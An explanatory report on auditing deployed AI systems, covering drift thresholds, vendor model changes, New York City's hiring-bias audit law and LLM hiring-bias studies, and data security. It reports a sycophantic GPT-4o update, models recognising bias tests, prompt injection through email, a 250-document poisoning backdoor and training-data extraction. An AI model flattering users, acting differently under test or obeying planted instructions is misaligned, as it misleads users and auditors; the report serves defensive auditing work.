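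Potgieter and colleagues also found that with 500 applicants and 10 bands, a moderate but real shift reached 0.25 only about 3 times in 10,000. A low rate is expected because the simulated shift had a true index of 0.10, and a large sample should give a figure near that. Many of those samples would still have prompted an investigation. The false alarms in small samples are a more serious problem.

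Their alternative is to decide first how much change is tolerable, for example that no band's share should move by more than 5 percentage points. A statistical test, adjusted for the number of applicants and bands, then shows whether the change exceeds that limit. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports a related argument, that standard tests on very large samples detect minuscule changes, but it is more useful to know whether a change is big enough to harm the model's predictions. Comparing applicants alone cannot fully determine whether a change is that big.

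### Wrong predictions with an index of zero

If the bank's next 1,000 applicants fall into exactly the original bands, with 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high, the index is zero. The bank lends to the middle and high bands. The model predicts that 8 per cent of borrowers in the middle band (24 people) and 2 per cent in the high band (4 people) will default.

Then interest rates rise, and people with the same incomes and credit histories find it harder to repay. The default rates are now 16 per cent and 5 per cent, so 58 people default instead of 28. The model's predictions are badly wrong, even though the application forms look the same as before.

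The bank can discover this only from outcomes, which arrive late. If the defaults came evenly over a year, the bank would see about five in the first month when it expected two, a difference that could easily be chance. By the time the pattern was clear, it would have approved many more loans using the same predictions.

Some outcomes are never known. The bank doesn't learn whether the 500 people it rejected would have repaid, so it is much more likely to notice when it lends to people who can't repay than when it rejects people who could. A chatbot that answers legal questions may be even harder to check, because often nobody records whether its advice was right.

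The bank could partly make up for late or missing outcome data by watching for early signs such as a missed first payment, having experts review a sample of rejections, or lending to a small random sample of people the model would reject. The last option gives the best evidence, but the bank will lose money on some of those loans. An auditor should ask which outcomes the bank has, how old they are, and whom they leave out.

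### From threshold to corrective action

GAO wants an organisation to set an acceptable range of drift in advance. The range should cover both data drift and model drift and reflect the risks of the particular use. Auditors check how the organisation chose the range and how drift outside it would be detected. If a component drifts outside the range, the organisation may need to retrain it. The organisation should then record the problem, the correction and the effect on the system's output.

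The bank might cap the default rate in each band at one and a half times the predicted rate. The limits are then 12 per cent for the middle band and 3 per cent for the high band, and default rates exceed both after the rise in interest rates. The breach triggers an alert to a named manager, who has two working days to respond. Staff then take over the lending decisions until developers have retrained the model and the validation team has tested the new version.

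An auditor can follow all of this in the records, from the date the bank set the limits to the default rate after the correction. If someone raised the middle band's limit from 12 to 17 per cent a week after the alert, that is a finding. The bank may have had a good reason, but it should have recorded the reason and had someone independent approve the change.

Retraining corrects drift by changing the model, so the last audit's test results no longer describe the model in use. Upstart's auditors had this problem when the company replaced the model they were testing. An audit report should state the version and period tested and list the changes that would require a new audit.

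### Models that vendors can change

An organisation that uses a general-purpose model often doesn't control it. If a bank builds an assistant on a vendor-hosted language model, the assistant's answers depend on that model, the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools it can use, and the documents it retrieves. A clerk who replaces the lending policy in the document store could cause the assistant to reject applicants it would have approved the day before, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

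Vendors do change things, sometimes by accident:

- On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. It began reversing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. One bug sent up to 16 per cent of requests to the wrong place, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) note in *Test Before You Deploy*.
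- In March and April 2026, three changes to products such as the programming tool Claude Code made them worse. They didn't affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so an auditor who tested only through the API would have missed them.

One of the changes to Claude Code was a line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. A broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after introducing it. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

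*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) examines how often hosted models change. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first pieces of text in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

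The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an auditor who tests an endpoint annually should expect roughly one change between audits. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI's 19 endpoints to more than two a year at Fireworks. Nearly all the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

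The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it can't show what changed or whether the change matters. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned. Newer methods work from ordinary text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method, run on 131 endpoints, that uses inputs for which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts and a statistical method that accumulates evidence of a change over time.

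A check like this can prompt the bank to run its regression tests, a fixed set of cases it repeats after every change. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping these cases by risk and setting a separate limit for each group, because a good overall score can hide a serious failure. For a programming assistant, they suggest that more than 95 per cent of the database code should pass its tests, all structured data should be in the right format, and there should be no security violations.

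One study ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. One piece of database code passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but identical prompts also gave varying results, so the failure could have been chance. Chance also makes it hard to check whether a model meets a strict limit. A model that breaks the required format once in every 100 answers would still pass 125 test runs in a row 28 per cent of the time.

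The bank also needs version records, so that an auditor can match each test result to the system that produced it, and rules for when to re-audit. Its rules might look like this:

| Change | What the bank records | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model | Version name and date of the switch | Staff run all regression tests, and auditors re-audit lending decisions before launch |
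| Staff edit the system prompt | Both texts and who approved the edit | Staff run all regression tests, and auditors return if a result exceeds its limit |
| The assistant gets a new tool | The tool and its permissions | Auditors review what the assistant can now do |
| Staff replace a document it retrieves | Both documents and the date | Staff rerun the cases that depend on that document |
| A routine check detects an unexplained change | Date and test results | Staff run all regression tests and ask the vendor for an explanation |

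### What NIST found missing

NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and were unsure what to measure.

Many of the gaps are in the steps from setting a threshold to correcting a problem. Participants wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Logs are often scattered across a system, so even an organisation that notices a problem may struggle to reconstruct what happened. Some participants didn't know what was supposed to happen after someone detected an anomaly.

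Rao and colleagues also list questions the field has not settled, including how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation. One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" A reasonable answer is that monitoring, like a model evaluation, only produces evidence for an auditor to judge. If the bank's own staff run the monitoring, it is one of the bank's controls, and an auditor still has to check that it works.

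The report collects opinions and published work, so it can't show how common each problem is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before cheap methods for detecting changes to hosted models came out. Those methods do little about missing outcomes or the choice of thresholds.

### Annual, event-triggered and continuous audits

An annual audit gives auditors time to interview staff, look for new kinds of failure and question the criteria. But if the bank's audit ends in January and a harmful change occurs in mid-April, nearly nine months could pass before the next audit begins. Even with the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires, the change could go undetected for up to three months.

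With event-triggered audits, auditors return when something important changes, such as the model or its permissions. This uses their time well if someone notices and reports the change, but gradual drift may never trigger an audit. A company could also split a large update into ten small ones, each below the threshold for a new audit, so the rules should limit the total change since the last audit as well as the size of each update.

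Continuous auditing uses automated tests that run constantly or at short intervals. It can find a problem within hours, but only if the tests cover it, and it produces false alarms. If the bank ran 20 tests a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would get about 73 false alarms a year. Staff who have dealt with dozens of false alarms may well ignore a real one.

For a system like the bank's, it makes the most sense to combine daily automated tests with targeted audits after serious breaches or major updates. A full annual audit can then examine the tests themselves and look for what they miss. A simple scorecard that rarely changes might need only the annual audit and a regular check on outcomes.

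This becomes much harder when an organisation uses many AI agents. If a company has 500 agents and each audit takes one team four weeks, it needs about 40 teams working all year to audit every agent once. Some agents also exist for only seconds.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed whether existing audit frameworks suit large-scale use of agents. They narrowed 20,973 search records to 124 full texts and then to 13 frameworks, including the NIST framework and those from Raji's and Lam's teams. They rated each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. To be ready for continuous assurance, a framework had to reach level 4 on all three, with reusable criteria, a constant supply of machine-readable evidence, and automatic checking of that evidence against the criteria.

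None of the 13 did. Raji's process reached level 2 for audit because it sets out clear stages, but it relies on documents that people have to write and read. The NIST framework scored 0 for audit because it has no method for reaching a conclusion. Some technical proposals collected evidence continuously but had no thresholds for judging it.

The review shows fairly convincingly that these frameworks can't run automatically, although few were meant to. Lupo and colleagues defined "fit for purpose" largely as the ability to automate and combine checks at scale, which put frameworks that rely on interviews and judgement at a disadvantage.

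Their own proposal breaks a claim, such as "this agent protects privacy", into objectives with thresholds and sources of evidence. Software tests each objective on a schedule or after a trigger, then combines the results into a pass or fail for the claim. It can combine claims into a profile of each system, and then of the whole organisation. They rated the proposal at level 4 on their own scale, and illustrated it by applying one of the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The example shows how the method would work, but not whether it would find faults that a periodic audit misses.

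Auditors could also reduce the workload by grouping agents. If 400 of the company's 500 agents share a model, a system prompt and a set of tools, an auditor could test that configuration thoroughly and then check that the 400 still match it. The auditor would still have to sample the agents' behavior in use, because identical agents can behave differently when given different data.

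## Bias and the audits New York City requires

A system can work exactly as it did on the day of its audit and still treat some groups worse than others. Suppose the bank with the loan-screening assistant also uses AI to screen job applicants. The training data may include too few people from one group for the model to learn what a good applicant from that group looks like. The labels, meaning the answers the model learns to predict, may also be consistently wrong. If managers underrated women for years and the bank trains the tool on their ratings, the tool will learn to underrate women too. It will still look accurate, because the bank will check it against the same ratings.

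Removing race and sex from the inputs doesn't solve this, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. For example, the name of a women's college reveals an applicant's sex almost as clearly as a tick box would. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave a language model real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the gaps between groups, though some of those gaps could reflect real differences between the applicants.

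Bias can also come from how people use a tool. Recruiters might accept its rejections of older applicants without question, but look again when it rejects someone from their own university. An auditor who tests only the model will not find this bias.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The simplest test compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8.

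US federal hiring guidelines include a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The bank's tool barely passes, since the ratio would be 0.78 if it had selected one fewer woman. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

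One weakness is that the rule ignores how many people applied. If 100 men and 100 women applied and each had a 45 per cent chance of selection, the numbers of men and women selected would still differ by ten or more about 18 per cent of the time. With 10,000 of each, a ratio of 0.8 would almost certainly not be due to chance. An auditor should therefore report a significance test with the ratio.

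Missing data can matter even more. Suppose another 20 people apply without stating their sex, and the tool selects none of them:

| The 20 applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| All men | 42% | 40% | 0.96 |

An audit that leaves these people out will report a ratio of 0.8, although the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.96.

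### Why fairness measures conflict

An impact ratio depends only on whom the tool selects. An auditor could instead ask how often the tool is right about each group, which takes four more quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who would do the job well.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.
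- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects.

If an auditor knows three of these, the fourth follows:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The derivation starts with the suitable people the tool selects, who make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. Multiplying that share by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group who are unsuitable but selected. Dividing the result by 1−p, the unsuitable share of the group, gives the false positive rate.

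Now suppose that two groups of 100 people apply, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and that the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 10 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
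| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The bank could call this tool fair, truthfully saying that suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview in either group and that those selected are equally likely to be suitable. A rejected applicant from group B could reply, also truthfully, that the impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and that unsuitable people in group A are four times as likely to get an interview as those in group B.

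The conflict follows from the groups' different base rates, so better engineering won't remove it unless the tool becomes perfect. If the bank insisted on selecting 50 people from each group, at least 30 of those from group B would be unsuitable. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, acknowledge that such "impossibility results" also apply to their fairness benchmark. The base rates may also be wrong, since they come from somebody's judgement of who does the job well. If managers underrated group B, its true base rate is higher than 20 per cent.

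A framework therefore has to specify which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable. Otherwise a company can pick whichever measure makes its tool look best. In hiring, the available data often limit the choice, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. New York City uses selection rates, and one practical reason to use them is that they don't require that information.

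### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If the bank gave equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's score, and never used the tool's score to overrule other conclusions, it would not need an audit.

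An auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor may still arrange the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the city does not approve auditors.

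The auditor has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The data should come from real use of the tool and may combine several employers' records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. Nobody may guess an applicant's race or sex when that information is missing, so the auditor reports how many people fall into an "unknown" category.

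Employers must publish on their websites a summary of the audit with its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

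The law sets no pass mark, and the department's guidance states that it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One example in the city's rules concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The women's ratio is 0.82, which looks acceptable, but only 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance may explain part of the gap. But under this law an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, however many applicants the figure was based on. Lam and colleagues would probably not call the law's minimum an audit, because their definition requires an outcome such as pass or fail.

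Other laws against discrimination still apply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Plaintiffs in such cases could use published ratios as evidence, so employers have a reason to avoid publishing them.

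The rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and report the group's numbers. In the city's example of a tool that screens CVs, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. They are 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, so an auditor could leave that ratio out. This would be defensible, since one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But an employer could then publish a table with every ratio above 0.8 year after year, and nobody would pool the years to see whether the gap was real.

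### Scores above the median

For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show how this measure can hide bias.

In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in one group and 14 in the other. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If an employer interviews only people who score above 64, it will interview about 16 per cent of the group with the wider spread and 1 per cent of the other, a ratio of 0.06. With a cut-off below 50, the group with the wider spread would be at a disadvantage instead.

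Filippi and colleagues also studied 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models, using a cut-off of 50 out of 100. In three of the 20 combinations of model and either sex or ethnicity, a group fell below four-fifths at the company's cut-off but not at the median. That is not a huge share, but the test was fairly favourable to using the median, because a cut-off in the middle of the scale should often be close to it. Results at the cut-off and at the median could differ much more for employers who interview only the top few applicants.

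Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off could use that instead. The city's measure does have the advantage of working when many employers share a tool but use different cut-offs. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so one of the busiest auditors under the law had already called the city's measure unreliable.

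### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one, while according to an industry report, more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. The difference is striking even though not all of that software falls under the law and not all of those companies hire in New York.

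About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had no apparent connection to the tool's behaviour. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would produce roughly equal results for every group whatever the tool did. Employers could pool their historical data, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit.

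Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but chance alone can produce a ratio that low. The city's rules produce 14 combined categories of sex and race, and each ratio compares a group with the group that did best. If each of the 14 groups had 50 people, and everyone had a 50 per cent chance of selection, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.6. Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in a draft of their own study. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and concluded that there was a substantial disparity. Even with no disparity, the spread across six groups would be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs.

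Because of missing data, the true ratios could be higher or lower than those reported. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the missing people belonged to the group in question and the tool had selected none of them, as in the table above. In that case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

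More than half of the audits also wrongly reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most of the demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the difficulties. They work for Eticas, a firm that built software to automate these audits.

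### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction at the time. Among those, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices, or about 5 and 4 per cent.

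The study can't show whether the 95 per cent of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist anyone. It might have missed the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have seen the results and decided not to publish them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the rules or falls outside them.

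Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

The financial incentives make this worse. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine rather than publish the evidence. This may help explain why 96 per cent of the impact ratios in an early set of 13 reports were above 0.8. Employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private, so the published audits probably make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

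### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mostly on complaints, and many never reached it. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators sent 75 per cent of the calls to the wrong place. The department also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, though no court or tribunal has confirmed them and one company may account for several. Still, a difference this large suggests that the department's reviews were of little use. DLA Piper reports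 that the department's staff had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches recruiters at work can judge how much weight they give the tool's score.

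Enforcement in general seems to be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client notice, describes a department with more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the city was building a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. But in August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the Comptroller's finding of "significant enforcement gaps".

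The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The study may produce useful evidence, but the law does not change the statistics required under Local Law 144 or set a passing score.

### Testing language models with changed names

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to read a CV and recommend whom to interview. Researchers usually test such models with a correspondence experiment, in which they compare the model's decisions on copies of an application that differ only in the name or a few other signs of race and sex. Because the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference must come from what those details suggest, which can include social class as well as race.

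An impact ratio can't show whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from the applicants' qualifications. When Gaebler and colleagues calculated ratios for 801 teaching applicants, the results also depended on the cut-off. If only the top mark of 5 counted as a selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3 there was little difference. These estimates were imprecise. The researchers then changed the names and pronouns in the applications and ran them through eight models, which generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher.

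Those models are now old, and Gao and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on a model's age. They gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of fictitious applicants for real American job adverts and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, made the same decision for both applicants in most pairs. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar, with most newer models favouring women.

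Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence about the older generation is thin, but the evidence that newer models don't share its bias is much stronger. The researchers point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

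*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models and found even less evidence of bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, they found no significant differences.

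The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and averaging results over five models can hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, which is in both studies, chose Black applicants about one percentage point more often.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. This was nearly twice the largest effect of race on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If the bank lists applicants alphabetically, those with names early in the alphabet may have a small advantage in every batch.

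The models also detected obvious tests. When four candidates had otherwise identical applications, the models ranked them as equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. When prompted for the purpose of the request, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent when the candidates' qualifications also varied. An auditor who relies on identical CVs side by side may therefore learn very little, and should vary the qualifications or compare applicants one at a time.

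### What the city's statistics would not show

Suppose the bank's language model selects 50 per cent of White applicants and 47 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.94, above four-fifths, even though the model rejects 3 in every 100 Black applicants because of their names. Now suppose the Black applicants are better qualified, so that the model would have selected 53 per cent of them without the penalty for their names. With the penalty, it selects 50 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1.

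The city's statistics also cover only selections and scores. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs. Every CV came in male and female versions for six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by between 1 and 3 per cent. A tool with this bias could select men and women equally often and still lead to lower pay for women.

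Most of these models are also old, and the CVs differed in more than names. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues also tested a sample of 300 CVs with the same wording for both sexes. In that test, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the wording, which would still matter if real applicants, or the people who write their references, describe men and women differently.

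Agents can also introduce bias through the actions they take before making a decision. Morla and colleagues let models ask for one more piece of information about an applicant and recorded how often the models did so for each group. An agent that asked Hispanic applicants for extra proof of their qualifications twice as often as others might discourage some of them from continuing. If those who continued passed at the usual rate, the impact ratio would look normal.

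Experiments with changed names have the opposite weakness, because a model that never receives names will pass them even if it marks people down for attending a women's college. The two methods work best together, and an auditor can already combine them because the city's rules set only a minimum. For the bank, the auditor could calculate the required ratios at the bank's own cut-off, then rerun a sample of real applications with different names and in a different order. The auditor should use the bank's own prompt and model version.

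The law also leaves out most decisions that AI agents make. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents fictional identities that differed in race, gender or politics and had them make everyday choices, such as how to book childcare. The agents' choices differed significantly between groups in 506 scenarios. For example, agents with Native American or Pacific Islander identities tended to avoid apps and official forms. The researchers searched for such cases and regenerated scenarios that showed no gap, so 506 doesn't indicate how common the problem is. But an agent that books childcare or fills in forms for someone could make choices based on a stereotype of that person, and the law wouldn't require an audit of it.

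## Data security and privacy

A bank that tests its hiring tool for bias needs to know applicants' race and sex, and it has to keep those records safe. An ordinary security audit checks who can open the database, whether it is encrypted, and whether departing staff lose access. AI systems need these controls too, but they can also leak data in other ways. A model can repeat parts of its training data to someone who has no access to the database, and an AI agent can send out a confidential file because an instruction hidden in an email told it to.

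### Following the data through the system

An auditor can start by tracing one person's details from collection to deletion:

| Where the data is | What can leak or go wrong | What an auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The bank gathers more than it needs, or buys records the seller had no right to share | A reason for each field, and records of where the data came from |
| Training | Someone plants false records, or staff copy real ones to unprotected machines | Checks on new sources, a locked copy of the approved data, limited access |
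| Stored model | Someone steals the model or gets it to reproduce training data | Protection as strict as for the training data, and tests for memorised records |
| Prompts | Staff paste customers' details into an outside vendor's model | Redaction, and a contract limiting what the vendor keeps and reuses |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant finds a file its user may not see, or reads a planted instruction | Permission checks on every search, and limits on the assistant's actions |
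| Outputs | An answer includes somebody else's details | Output filters, with a measured miss rate |
| Logs | Full copies of prompts and answers pile up for years | A deletion date, and access records that somebody reads |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), advises that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. A company that closely guards its customer database would therefore generally need to protect a model trained on that database too, rather than leave it on a shared drive.

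They also compare an ordinary database query, which a programmer can restrict tightly, with an AI search by meaning, whose results are harder to control. At the bank, a search for "customers in financial difficulty" might return a manager's note about a colleague's debts. The safest control is to withhold from the model any document the user isn't allowed to read, because a model can disclose anything it receives, even when instructed not to. To test this, an auditor can plant a fake file that only managers may read, log in as a junior clerk and ask the assistant about it.

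Filters need testing too. GAO's ratings of Homeland Security's tool for detecting personal data did not cover how much the tool missed.

### Attacks that ordinary security audits miss

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to attacks on AI systems, classifies them by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An auditor can use the same categories to describe a test. A model that resists attacks from a customer who can only type questions may still be vulnerable to an employee who has a copy of its weights.

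An attacker may need few documents to poison a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data that included planted documents. About 250 were enough to install a hidden trigger in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour might take more documents.

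The result still undermines the common reassurance that an attacker would have to control a noticeable share of the data. Spot checks don't help much. If 250 malicious documents are among 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Auditors should therefore ask where the data came from and who could add to it.

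An attacker can also recover training data from a finished model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how about $200 of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. The model, now old, had rarely repeated such text in normal conversation, so an auditor who asked ordinary questions would probably have found nothing. A better test requires the developer to add invented records, such as fake account numbers, to the data before training. Afterwards the auditor checks whether the model assigns those numbers a higher probability than other invented numbers it never saw.

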